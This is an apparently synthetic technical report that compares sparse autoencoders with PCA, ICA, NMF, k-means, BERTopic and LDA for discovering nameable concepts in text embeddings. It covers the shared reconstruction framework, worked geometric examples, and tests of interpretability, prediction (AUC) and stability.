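# Sparse autoencoders compared with PCA, ICA, NMF, clustering and topic models for extracting concepts from text embeddings

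## What is being compared and by which standards

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), clustering and topic models all describe a large collection of texts using a smaller set of recurring parts. This report calls these parts *components*, though the literature also calls them features, factors, topics, latents or neurons. Ideally, a component stands for a concept, which is a property of a text that fits in a short phrase and that a reader can judge present or absent, such as "mentions food poisoning".

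Social scientists use these methods to study, for instance, which features of a headline predict clicks. Auditors have started to use them to find out what LLM judges reward. These judges are language models that score or compare other models' answers.

### Text embeddings and activations

Most of the methods start from text embeddings. A text embedding is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that a model computes for a whole text, so that similar texts get similar vectors. OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings* gives 1,536 numbers as the default length for the model text-embedding-3-small, and the length is the same for one sentence as for several pages.

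Nobody can tell from those two numbers what the text was about. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that an embedding has to represent far more concepts than it has coordinates, so each concept is spread over many coordinates and each coordinate contributes to many concepts. Another, simpler reason is that search and recommendation use only the distances between embeddings. Rotating all the vectors together would change their coordinates but not those distances, so nothing in that use ties a concept to a particular coordinate.

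An activation is also a vector, but it comes from inside a language model while the model processes a text, and there is usually one per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Components extracted from activations therefore differ from those extracted from text embeddings. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give examples of both in *Position*. Their examples from activations include components for two-digit numbers between 10 and 20 and for "something that ends in 'it'", while those from embeddings of news headlines include components for protest, economic inequality and cats.

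The difference also matters to an auditor because reading activations requires access to the inside of the model under study, while embeddings can come from any model. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) studied three commercial models as judges and embedded the competing answers with OpenAI's small model. Its components therefore describe the texts that the judges compared, but do not directly describe the judges' internal computations. Results also do not automatically carry over between the two settings. For example, a workshop abstract, *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, reports higher interpretability scores for SAEs on embeddings than on activations.

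### Four steps, with one restaurant review

Whatever the method, the work has the same four steps: embed the texts, fit components, name the components, use them. Take a short review: "The food was delicious and the waiter was friendly. We will be back." (The first sentence comes from a code sample in OpenAI's guide. The second is an addition.)

The embedding model turns the review into 1,536 numbers. The analyst also embeds a large collection of other reviews, because finding components requires many texts. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) and later papers start the same way, using a ready-made embedding model without retraining it.

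Next the analyst fits the components. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, fitted an SAE to 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews without using the star ratings. This produces a set of components and, for every review, a value for how active each component is.

At this point the components are only numbered columns. To name one, researchers now mostly use automated interpretation, in which a language model receives texts where the component is strongly active and texts where it is weak or absent, then writes a phrase that distinguishes the two groups. One phrase from the Yelp data was "mentions plans to return to the restaurant", and the sample review ought to score high on that component. A second model can then check the phrase. O'Neill and colleagues use an "Interpreter" model to write the label from the five most active texts and some inactive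 ones, and a "Predictor" model to guess from the label whether the component is active on other texts. The fidelity of the description is how well such guesses match the component's true activity.

The last step is to use the concepts. Movva and colleagues looked for concepts that go with high and low ratings, and found that plans to return predict more stars and food-safety problems predict fewer. An auditor would use the judge's verdict instead of the stars. The last two steps can come in either order. Movva and colleagues first selected the 20 components that best predicted the rating and named only those, since naming each one requires calls to a language model. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the same sequence as encoding, selection and interpretation.

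### The methods

PCA finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The sample review gets a score on every direction, which can be positive or negative but is rarely exactly zero.

ICA also finds directions and scores each text on them, but its directions are those where the distribution of scores differs as much as possible from a bell curve. If most texts score near zero on a direction and a few score very high, the direction is more likely to reflect one thing than a blend of many.

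NMF represents each text as a sum of parts in non-negative amounts, so no part cancels another. Its input must also be non-negative, as word counts are, so an analyst has to transform raw embeddings, which contain negative values, before using it.

Clustering assigns each text to a group of similar texts. K-means, the usual algorithm, puts each text in the group whose centre is nearest. The sample review goes in only one group, although it mentions food, service and a return visit.

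A topic model describes each text as a mixture of topics. In the classic topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic is a set of probabilities over words, and the model uses word counts rather than embeddings. It might describe the sample review as mostly a food topic with some service. Grootendorst's BERTopic is also called a topic model, but it is built on clustering. It embeds the documents, clusters the embeddings and labels each cluster with its characteristic words.

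An SAE is a small neural network that reconstructs each embedding from a few components of a larger learned set. The analyst chooses the number of components that may be active for one text, called the sparsity or *k*. The SAE uses only a few per text because a whole collection may contain thousands of concepts, while a single review contains a handful. Sizes vary widely. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072 components and 16 active per text, as well as larger ones, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues used 32 components with 4 active.

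### Where the comparison came from

Text analysts factorised tables of word counts long before they had neural embeddings. Latent semantic analysis, from around 1990, applied a close relative of PCA to these tables. Probabilistic topic models followed, with pLSI in 1999 and LDA in 2003. Around 2020, according to Girrbach and Akata's *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025), several groups began treating clusters of document embeddings as topics, which led to BERTopic.

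SAEs came to text embeddings from a different line of work. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces them from image representations in the early 2010s to word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) in 2018, and then to the activations of language models, where they drew wide attention from 2023. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues applied them to embeddings of whole texts, training on the abstracts of more than 420,000 papers in astronomy and computer science. A year later, Movva and colleagues added the prediction of an outcome and used BERTopic as one of their baselines. Girrbach and Akata derive the training objective of an SAE from a version of LDA adapted to embeddings. If they are right, SAEs are closely related to some of the topic models they are compared with.

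### Three standards

**Can the components be named?** A component passes if a short description predicts where it is active on texts that were not used to write the description. New texts are needed because a language model can nearly always find something that any five texts share, even if it doesn't describe the component. Wedgwood and colleagues, whose components capture differences between two answers, drew 100 further pairs for each component and had a model mark which answer better fitted the description. They counted the component as interpretable if the marks matched its activity better than chance would explain. That is a fairly low bar, since a description can do better than chance and still be wrong in many cases.

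Texts set aside in this way are called held-out data, and the same precaution applies to prediction. Movva and colleagues trained on 200,000 Yelp reviews, used another 10,000 to choose the SAE's settings, and kept a further 10,000 for the final evaluation. If a pattern is only a quirk of the training reviews, there is no reason to expect it in the final 10,000.

**Do they predict?** When the outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a judge preferred the first answer, the usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, two good reviews and three bad ones make six good-bad pairs, and a predictor that gives the good review the higher score in five of them has an AUC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, so predictors are judged by their distance from 0.5. Wedgwood and colleagues describe a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 as a 138% improvement,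 which is the increase from 0.13 to 0.31 after subtracting 0.5 from both figures.

A single concept can have a low AUC even when its effect is strong. Among the headlines that Movva and colleagues analysed, mentioning photography or images was associated with a 26-point higher chance of winning more clicks, the largest gap in their list, but that concept alone had an AUC of 0.51. Presumably few headlines mention images, so most pairs are tied on this concept.

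The AUC also depends on which inputs are used for prediction. Wedgwood and colleagues computed it from the values of the components. Movva and colleagues discarded those values at the end, had a language model mark whether each named concept was present in each held-out text, and predicted from the marks. The second procedure loses anything that a vague name fails to capture, so the AUCs from the two studies should not be compared.

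An analyst who tests 20 components at the customary 5% level should expect one to pass by luck even if none is related to the outcome. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and 0.05 divided by 20 gives the 0.0025 that Movva and colleagues required. Wedgwood and colleagues apply the same correction to their naming test. The correction is strict and will reject some real but weak patterns. It also accounts only for the tests the analyst counts, so it leaves out any from earlier runs with other settings that were discarded.

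**Stability** is the extent to which a method gives the same components, and leads to the same conclusions, when it is rerun with another random seed or another sample of the data. The seed matters because it determines the random numbers from which many of these methods start. Components and conclusions are separate tests, and one can be stable without the other. For example, an SAE might give one component for rude staff on the first run and split it into rude waiters and rude managers on the second, but the finding that rudeness lowers star ratings would still hold.

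A method can pass one of these standards and fail another. In the judge study, Wedgwood and colleagues extracted 32 components with each of several methods. Of the SAE's components, 18 passed the naming test, but all 32 together predicted GPT-5.1's verdicts with an AUC of only 0.61. When the researchers instead trained a neural network on the verdicts and ran PCA on one of its layers, the AUC rose to 0.81, but at most 4 of the 32 components passed the naming test.

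Ordinary PCA finds the same components whatever the seed, but few of them can be named. The data alone determine their directions, apart from a possible flip of sign, so only a new sample of texts can change them. In the same study, 4 of its 32 components passed the naming test, with an AUC of 0.63.

Clusters can be easy to name and still depend on the random seed. The k-means example in OpenAI's guide sorts food reviews into four clearly labelled clusters, with one about dog food, one of negative reviews and two of positive reviews. The code fixes the seed at 42, and with another seed the algorithm could divide the positive reviews differently, into groups just as easy to name. SAEs have a similar weakness, at least when trained on activations, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), cited in *A Testable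 Theory of Atomic Features* (2026).

For all the embedding figures above, O'Neill, Movva, Wedgwood and their co-authors used text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI released in January 2024 according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. The rankings may not hold for other embedding models.

### Known and unknown concepts

How the standards apply depends on whether the analyst already has a concept in mind. Someone who asks "does this review mention food poisoning?" has one and needs a detector, commonly a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled examples to detect that one concept in a vector. Someone who asks "what do one-star reviews have in common?" has no concept to label yet and needs to discover one. Peng and colleagues describe the concept as an input to detection and an output of discovery. They think SAEs are better suited to discovery.

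"Unknown" here means only that people may not know a concept predicts the outcome, even if the concept itself is familiar. Every editor knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it is one of the things in a headline that predict clicks.

Missed examples also matter less for discovery than for detection. A component that misses a third of the food-poisoning reviews is a bad detector, but it may still be useful for discovery if it brings the concept to the analyst's attention. As Peng and colleagues point out, the analyst can then annotate the texts for the concept directly, test whether it predicts the outcome, and stop using the component.

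## What each method assumes and what theory predicts

Most of these methods solve versions of one problem. They write each embedding x as a weighted sum of a fixed stock of vectors, one per component:

x ≈ z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + zₘcₘ

All texts in the collection share the vectors c₁ to cₘ, but each text has its own weights z₁ to zₘ, which make up its code. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that k-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs all minimise the squared distance between x and the weighted sum of these vectors, totalled over the collection, each under a different constraint. The paper studied activations of image classifiers, but the algebra is the same for any set of vectors. ICA adds a second criterion to this squared distance, and LDA applies the same kind of sum to word frequencies.

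| Method | Component vectors | Code of one text |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | at right angles, in order of decreasing variance | m signed weights, rarely zero |
| ICA | other directions in the space that PCA keeps | m signed weights, as far from a bell curve as possible |
| NMF | non-negative | non-negative weights, some of them zero |
| K-means | cluster centres | a single 1, otherwise zeros |
| LDA | probabilities over words | proportions that add up to 1 |
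| BERTopic | clusters, each with a list of words | one cluster or none |
| TopK SAE | free, often more of them than the embedding has coordinates | at most k positive weights, otherwise zeros |

A method with looser constraints reconstructs its input more closely but sets fewer weights to zero. On the last layers of three image networks, Fel and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.54 to 0.73 for PCA, 0.57 to 0.75 for NMF and 0.66 to 0.84 for k-means. PCA set no weights to zero, while NMF set 44% to 68% of them to zero and k-means set 95%.

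### PCA and ICA

PCA first subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding. Its first component is the unit vector u that maximises the variance of u·x, where x is a centred embedding, and each later component maximises the variance that remains. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no set of m vectors reconstructs the centred embeddings with a smaller squared error than the first m components. *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA* (2015) describes PCA as the optimal linear autoencoder. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each of the m components, and the decoder multiplies each component by its dot product and adds up the results.

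This optimality is a property of the space that the m vectors span. Rotating the vectors within that space leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so good reconstruction is no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. Only the rule of decreasing variance determines the axes, and concepts need not follow that rule. Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA leaves out any concept that is equally present in every example, because such a concept has no variance.

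ICA uses the freedom to rotate. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, describe the procedure for language-model activations, and it works the same way on embeddings:

1. Centre the data, as in PCA.
2. Whiten it: take the PCA scores and divide each by its standard deviation. The cloud of texts now has variance 1 in every direction, so variance can no longer distinguish the axes.
3. Rotate the axes until the scores along them look as little like a bell curve as possible.

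A simple measure for the last step is excess kurtosis. For scores s with variance 1, it is the average of s⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a bell curve. Software often replaces s⁴ with a function less sensitive to outliers, such as log cosh s.

*Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) writes the ICA model as X = AS, where the rows of S are statistically independent sources and the square matrix A mixes them into the observed coordinates. Mixtures of independent sources tend to be closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves, so the least Gaussian directions should be the unmixed sources. This argument fails for sources that are Gaussian. Because A is square, the model cannot have more sources than coordinates.

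There is some evidence that ICA's extra step helps. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) reports clearer patterns along ICA axes than PCA axes in word embeddings. *S³* (2024) runs ICA on a matrix of document embeddings and treats each axis as a topic.

The rotation does not always affect prediction, though. If PCA and ICA both keep m components, each ICA score is a weighted sum of the m PCA scores, and vice versa, so any linear predictor built on one set can be rewritten exactly in terms of the other. A linear or logistic regression that uses all m components without a penalty therefore makes the same predictions from both sets and has the same AUC.

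PCA and ICA can give different predictions once the analyst selects components or adds a penalty. Movva and colleagues select components with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the regression coefficients and pushes many of them to zero. That sum depends on the axes. A penalty on squared coefficients doesn't change under rotation, but it does change when whitening rescales the components. So when a study reports different AUCs for PCA and ICA with the same number of components, the first thing to check is how it fitted the predictor.

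The other methods don't have this equivalence. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the codes of NMF and k-means are non-linear functions of the data, unlike those of PCA, and conjectures that this may be essential for extracting concepts. Because cluster memberships are non-linear, a linear predictor on them can represent patterns that no linear predictor on the raw embedding can. PCA and ICA don't provide this benefit, although dropping some components may still reduce overfitting.

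### NMF, clusters and topics

NMF requires non-negative input, but raw text embeddings contain negative numbers. One common workaround is to add a constant to each coordinate to make every value non-negative. This moves the origin, and because NMF represents each text as a non-negative sum of parts measured from the origin, the choice of constant affects which parts it finds. Another common workaround is semi-non-negative factorisation, which keeps the weights non-negative but allows the component vectors to have negative entries. This is close to an SAE, which also limits the number of active components and uses an encoder to compute the weights.

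K-means looks for m centres that minimise the total squared distance from each text to its centre. It alternates between assigning every text to the nearest centre and moving every centre to the average of its texts, until nothing changes.

BERTopic puts clustering inside a longer sequence. In its standard form, once it has the embeddings, it:

1. compresses them to a few dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring texts close together;
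2. clusters them with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves isolated texts unassigned;
3. joins all the texts of a cluster into one long document and counts its words;
4. scores each word by its frequency in the cluster times log(1 + A/f), where f is the word's frequency across all clusters and A is the average number of words per cluster.

The highest-scoring words become the cluster's label. These scores are based on word counts, not on the embeddings used to form the clusters, so if a cluster formed because its texts share a sarcastic tone, the label may not reveal it.

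LDA models each text as if it were generated at random. It first draws the text's topic proportions θ₁ to θₘ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions. For each word position, it then draws a topic according to those proportions and a word from that topic's word probabilities. Fitting LDA means estimating the topics and each text's proportions from the observed words, usually by approximation because the exact calculation is intractable.

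Under LDA, the expected frequency of a word in a text is the average of its frequencies in the topics, weighted by the text's topic proportions. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) notes that this is a product of two non-negative matrices, the form that NMF also uses. In both methods, different topics and proportions can therefore produce the same word frequencies. One condition that removes this ambiguity is that every topic has at least one word that no other topic uses.

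### The TopK sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues' SAE computes a code from an embedding x in four lines:

- Encoder: a = E(x − b₀) + b₁
- Selection: z = ReLU(TopK(a))
- Decoder: x̂ = Cz + b₂
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

The matrix E has one row per component, so the encoder gives every component a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any remaining negative scores to zero, so a text can have fewer than k active components. The columns of C are the component vectors, and b₀, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to reduce the average loss plus an auxiliary term that discourages permanently inactive components.

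*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) places SAEs close to the older field of dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, and notes that most SAEs assume a linear relationship between concepts and vectors. Classical sparse coding searches for the best code separately for each input. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) argued that this search required a lot of computation, and that autoencoders trained with sparsity penalties sometimes failed to give a sparse code for every input. Keeping only the k largest scores solves both problems, but one matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off may miss the best sparse code.

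SAEs can also enforce sparsity with an L1 penalty on the code or with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so k is only the average number kept per input. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compare the two in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, using embeddings of satellite pixels with 64 or 128 coordinates. They gave PCA, ICA and NMF as many components as coordinates and the SAEs between 512 and 2,048, then compared reconstructions using equal numbers of active components. The SAE still has an advantage in this comparison, because with 16 active components it can choose a different 16 for each pixel, while PCA has to use the same leading 16 for all of them.

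K-means is nearly a special case of the TopK SAE. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe it as an autoencoder whose code contains a single 1 and whose decoder returns the matching centre. The assignment step also has the form of an SAE encoder. The squared distance from x to a centre c is

‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2c·x + ‖c‖²

and ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of c·x − ‖c‖²/2. An SAE with k = 1, encoder weights c and offset −‖c‖²/2 selects exactly that component. The remaining difference is strength. K-means fixes the weight at 1, so all texts in a cluster get the same reconstruction, while the SAE's weight can vary from text to text.

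When k is above 1, the SAE can also combine components. Clustering with 32 clusters gives 32 possible reconstructions, while an SAE with 32 components and 4 active, the setting in Wedgwood and colleagues' judge study, gives 35,960 possible combinations, without counting differences in activation strength.

Budd and colleagues also prove that an SAE is less accurate than another method of the same general kind, which clusters the data and then runs a separate PCA inside each cluster. In a small test on 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAE's error lay between that of k-means and that of this combined method. But the combined method gives each cluster its own components, so the first weight means unrelated things in different clusters. The SAE gives up some accuracy to keep one set of components for all the data, which an analyst needs in order to name the components.

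### Three concepts in a plane

Suppose that an embedding has only two coordinates, and that each text expresses one of three equally frequent concepts, located at

c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), c₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, so their average is zero. The horizontal variance is (1 + 1/4 + 1/4)/3 = 1/2 and the vertical variance is (0 + 3/4 + 3/4)/3 = 1/2. In a direction at angle φ, the three concepts lie at cos φ, cos(φ − 120°) and cos(φ − 240°), and the variance is again 1/2. Because the variance is the same in every direction, it doesn't determine which axes PCA returns. On a real sample, noise would determine them.

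The fourth moment is (1 + 1/16 + 1/16)/3 = 3/8 horizontally, (0 + 9/16 + 9/16)/3 = 3/8 vertically, and 3/8 in every other direction, so kurtosis-based ICA has no preferred axis either. The third moment does vary, as cos(3φ)/4, so a criterion based on skewness could find one of the concepts. But ICA has only two axes here, and the second would have to be at right angles to the first, so it would match neither of the other two concepts.

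Unequal frequencies make the principal components unique, but the components still don't each match a single concept. If half the texts express c₁ and a quarter express each of the others, the variance is 9/16 horizontally and 3/8 vertically. The first principal component has c₁ at one end and the other two concepts at the opposite end. The second contrasts c₂ with c₃, so it would need two names, one for each end.

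Three clusters recover the concepts, with a centre on each. Three SAE components also recover them if c₁, c₂ and c₃ serve as both the encoder and decoder vectors and all offsets are zero. A text at c₁ then scores 1, −1/2 and −1/2 on the three components, and keeping only the largest score gives the code (1, 0, 0).

A text that expresses the first two concepts lies at c₁ + c₂ = (1/2, √3/2), at distance 1 from both c₁ and c₂ and distance 2 from c₃. K-means has to assign it to one of the two nearer clusters, and the choice is arbitrary. The same SAE with k = 2 gives it the scores 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both correct components are active. Texts with one concept still activate only one component, because ReLU removes the −1/2 that TopK would otherwise keep.

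However, the SAE gets the strengths wrong. It gives (1/2, 1/2, 0) instead of the ideal code (1, 1, 0), so the reconstruction is half as far from the origin as it should be. No linear encoder can get the strengths right for all texts with one or two concepts. The first component would need a score of 1 at c₁, at c₁ + c₂ and at c₁ + c₃, so moving along c₂ or c₃ could not change its score. Since those two vectors span the plane, the score would have to be the same for every text, including texts without the first concept. The error hardly matters for naming concepts, because the right components are active, but it is a reason not to read an SAE's weights as exact amounts.

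NMF requires non-negative data, so the points must first be shifted. Adding 1/2 to the first coordinate and √3/2 to the second makes all three points non-negative but moves c₃ to the origin. Two components then reconstruct everything, and the third concept is represented by the absence of both. Semi-non-negative factorisation needs no shift, but with three components it can reconstruct every point in the plane using any three vectors that surround the origin, so reconstruction doesn't favour the concept vectors over the alternatives. Limiting the number of active components resolves this ambiguity, but only if texts express few concepts at a time, because a text with all three lies at c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = (0, 0), the same point as a text with none.

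### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

LDA generates words, so an additional argument has to connect it to embeddings. Freyaldenhoven supplies one for the case where a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. If the words come from a mixture of topics, the expected embedding is

θ₁c₁ + θ₂c₂ + … + θₘcₘ

where cⱼ is the average word vector under topic j. This holds for any word vectors, even random ones. Because the proportions add up to 1, three topics give a triangle with a pure text at each corner.

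The triangle shows when clustering should work. If its three corners are equally far apart and the cluster centres lie on them, every text with more than half its weight on one topic is nearest to that topic's centre. Texts may instead gather around typical mixtures of topics. Freyaldenhoven proves that k-means can then stop at the right grouping if each text's distance from its own typical mixture is at most a quarter of the smallest distance between two typical mixtures. The proof doesn't guarantee that k-means will reach this grouping from a random start. Modern embedding models also don't simply average independent words, so for them the result is more a reason to try clustering than a proof that it works.

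Under this model, a text divided equally between two topics lies at (c₁ + c₂)/2, halfway from the origin to the point c₁ + c₂ in the worked example. The two points have the same direction and differ only in total strength. Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model includes both proportions and strength. A text again has proportions θ drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, and its embedding is a sum of random contributions plus noise. The number of contributions is random with mean ρ. Each contribution belongs to a topic drawn according to θ, and has a random positive strength and a direction scattered around that topic's vector.

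Their derivation of the SAE loss rests on three assumptions:

- **Many small contributions.** The mean number ρ grows without limit while the typical strength shrinks, so that the total stays finite. Formally, each strength follows a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape α₀ and rate β, and the product ρα₀ approaches a constant κ.
- **No scatter in direction.** Every contribution from topic j points exactly along cⱼ.
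- **Independence.** Once the proportions are given, the total strength from one topic carries no information about the total from another.

The first step is to add up the contributions from each topic. Topic j has about ρθⱼ of them, and when gamma variables with the same rate are added, their shapes add too. The topic's total strength therefore follows a gamma distribution with shape κθⱼ. By independence, the strength s of the whole text has shape κ. The share of s that comes from each topic varies around θⱼ, but varies little if κ is large, so Girrbach and Akata replace the shares with θ itself. The embedding becomes

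x = s(θ₁c₁ + … + θₘcₘ) + noise

Setting zⱼ = sθⱼ turns this into the decoder of an SAE, with non-negative weights that add up to s.

The most probable solution, also called the maximum a posteriori estimate, is the pair (s, θ) with the highest probability density given x. Finding it is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that density. If the noise has variance σ² in each coordinate and the Dirichlet distribution has parameters α₁ to αₘ, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant,

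‖x − Σ zⱼcⱼ‖²/2σ² + βs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − αⱼ) log θⱼ

With κ = 1 and every αⱼ = 1, the last two terms vanish. Since s is the sum of the weights, what remains is

‖x − Σ zⱼcⱼ‖²/2σ² + β(z₁ + … + zₘ)

which is squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, the loss of one standard kind of SAE.

Replacing the shares with θ requires a large κ, but the last step sets κ to 1, where the shares can be far from θ. The final formula is therefore exact for the simplified model but only loosely related to the original account of many small contributions.

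The result also depends on the coordinates, because the most probable value is the peak of a density, and changing coordinates can move that peak. For instance, the most probable area of a random square need not be the square of its most probable side length. Girrbach and Akata find the peak in terms of total strength s and proportions. Using the weights z₁ to zₘ instead adds (m − 1) log s to the quantity being minimised. With κ = 1, that term falls to minus infinity as s approaches zero, so the most probable code for every text would be all zeros. Setting κ = m instead restores the L1 loss and amounts to giving each weight an independent exponential distribution.

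So the L1 loss matches a topic model under particular choices of prior and coordinates. This makes it reasonable to read an SAE's components as themes that add up to a text, which Girrbach and Akata prefer to treating each one as something to adjust inside a model. The match doesn't establish that embedding models produce vectors the way the topic model describes. For TopK SAEs, which Movva and colleagues used, Girrbach and Akata replace the topic model's distribution over weights with a fixed limit of k active topics, which they call an approximation. The theory doesn't guarantee good topics, so their paper tests topic quality with separate scores.

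Document embeddings carry sentiment, length and style as well as themes. This may help an auditor, since a judge could well be rewarding length or style.

### When concepts occur together

The third assumption, independence, is doubtful for ordinary text. In restaurant reviews, complaints about rude staff and slow service presumably tend to appear together. If they always did, the embeddings would contain only the sum of the two, and no unsupervised method could separate them.

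Partial overlap affects the methods differently. PCA scores are uncorrelated by construction, so two correlated concepts can't both be components. Suppose complaints about rudeness and slowness have perpendicular directions, equal variance and a positive correlation, and nothing else in the embeddings is correlated with them. PCA then returns one component for their sum and one for their difference, however weak the correlation. We might call the first "bad service", but the second would contrast rude, fast restaurants with polite, slow ones, which most readers wouldn't think to look for.

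ICA assumes that components are fully independent, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and real data satisfy it only roughly. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) uses the remaining dependence to link the ICA components of word embeddings into a tree based on how strongly they are related. An analyst could do something similar with texts to group related components.

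An SAE may merge the two concepts into one component. Coding two perpendicular unit vectors separately, each with weight 1, gives an L1 penalty of 2. Coding the same text with one component that points along their sum gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. In the worked example, where c₁ + c₂ has length 1, merging reduces the penalty from 2 to 1. Under TopK, merging frees one of the k active places for another component. So if a pair is frequent and the SAE has components to spare, a component for the pair reduces the loss, possibly alongside one for each concept.

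Nested concepts also violate independence, since a review that mentions food poisoning necessarily mentions food. Girrbach and Akata suggest that hierarchical SAEs might help. One type, the Matryoshka SAE, requires a small first group of components to reconstruct the embedding on its own before the rest add detail. This encourages the first group to represent broad concepts and the later components to represent finer ones. Benson and colleagues put a fifth of the components in the first group.

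### When a concept is not a direction

Some concepts are ordered, like temperature, or cyclic, like the days of the week. Methods differ in how they represent even a straight scale from short to long answers. PCA or ICA can represent it with one signed component, which is why Liu and Han inspect both ends of an ICA component when needed. An SAE's weights can't be negative, so it needs one component for long answers and another for short ones.

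Curves are harder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements of days, years, colours and temperatures in the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a curve:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of components spans the space that contains the curve, and their weights change smoothly along it.
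- In *shattering*, each component covers its own stretch of the curve.
- In *dilution*, many components overlap and no small group accounts for the whole.

Reconstruction error can be zero even when the components a method finds are not distinct concepts. Suppose that the texts lie all around a circle, as they might for a cyclical concept such as the time of year. Any point on the circle is a non-negative combination of two of the vectors c₁, c₂ and c₃ from the worked example, so an ideal code with k = 2 reconstructs the whole circle without error. An analyst might name the three components without noticing that they are arbitrary points on one continuous concept. The vectors would fit equally well if all three were rotated by 20 degrees. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom may partly explain why SAEs are unstable between training runs.

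They first tested the idea on artificial data, mixing a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Capture was best with about four active components. Fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. They then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs showed dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more components than the space around it has dimensions. For calendar years, some components responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

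An SAE can therefore reconstruct a concept well even when no single component represents it. Bhalla and colleagues address this by grouping components according to whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and also found one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, because components that respond to several things at once blur the groups.

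A single curve is easier to find with PCA. Two principal components contain a flat circle exactly, so plotting the texts on them would show it, although neither axis would have a useful name. Plots help less with a whole collection, where many concepts overlap and the first few components mix them. Bhalla and colleagues got their clear plots by writing sentences that differed mainly in the concept of interest, so they had to know the concept first. Their experiments used activations, so they don't show how common such curves are in text embeddings.

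## Tests of whether the components can be named

A method can reconstruct embeddings well using components that nobody can describe, so researchers test separately whether the components can be named. They use several tests, and which method scores best can depend on the test.

### How researchers score names

The most direct test is to have a language model label each component, then check how well the label predicts where the component is active. O'Neill and colleagues did this for the SAEs they had trained on paper abstracts. GPT-4o labelled each component from its five most active abstracts and some inactive ones. GPT-4o-mini then used the label to judge six new abstracts, one at a time, three with the component active and three without. It rated its confidence that the component was active from −1 to +1. The score is the correlation between these ratings and whether the component was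 in fact active. A label that separates the two groups perfectly scores close to 1, and a useless label averages about 0.

The median score was between 0.85 and 0.98 on 272,000 astronomy abstracts and between 0.65 and 0.71 on 153,000 computer science abstracts, depending on the size and sparsity of the SAE. Each score is a correlation over only six abstracts, so random answers would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.45. This makes the score of a single component unreliable, but the median over thousands of components is much steadier.

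SAEs with fewer components, and fewer of them active per text, scored higher. O'Neill and colleagues think this is because these SAEs' components are coarser and easier to identify. If so, a fair comparison between methods needs the same number of components from each. It also needs the same texts, because the difference in scores between astronomy and computer science is as large as many reported differences between methods. The scores compare only SAEs, so they don't show whether PCA or clustering would have scored lower.

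Topic models describe a component by a list of words, and the usual test of such a list is intruder detection. A judge sees several of the component's top words plus one word from another component, and tries to pick the intruder. This is easy if the top words belong together. Random guessing finds the intruder one-sixth of the time with six words and one-fifth of the time with five.

A coherence rating is simpler. The judge reads the top words and rates from 0 to 100 how well they fit a single category. However, a method can score well by returning the same good topic repeatedly, as happened in Girrbach and Akata's tests. On a collection of tweets, a topic model called FASTopic returned 50 topics with practically identical top words, and the judge still gave them an average rating of 61. Intruder detection revealed the problem. Its accuracy was 14%, about the level of guessing, because the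 supposed intruders came from the same list as the other words. Researchers therefore report the diversity of the topics alongside their coherence.

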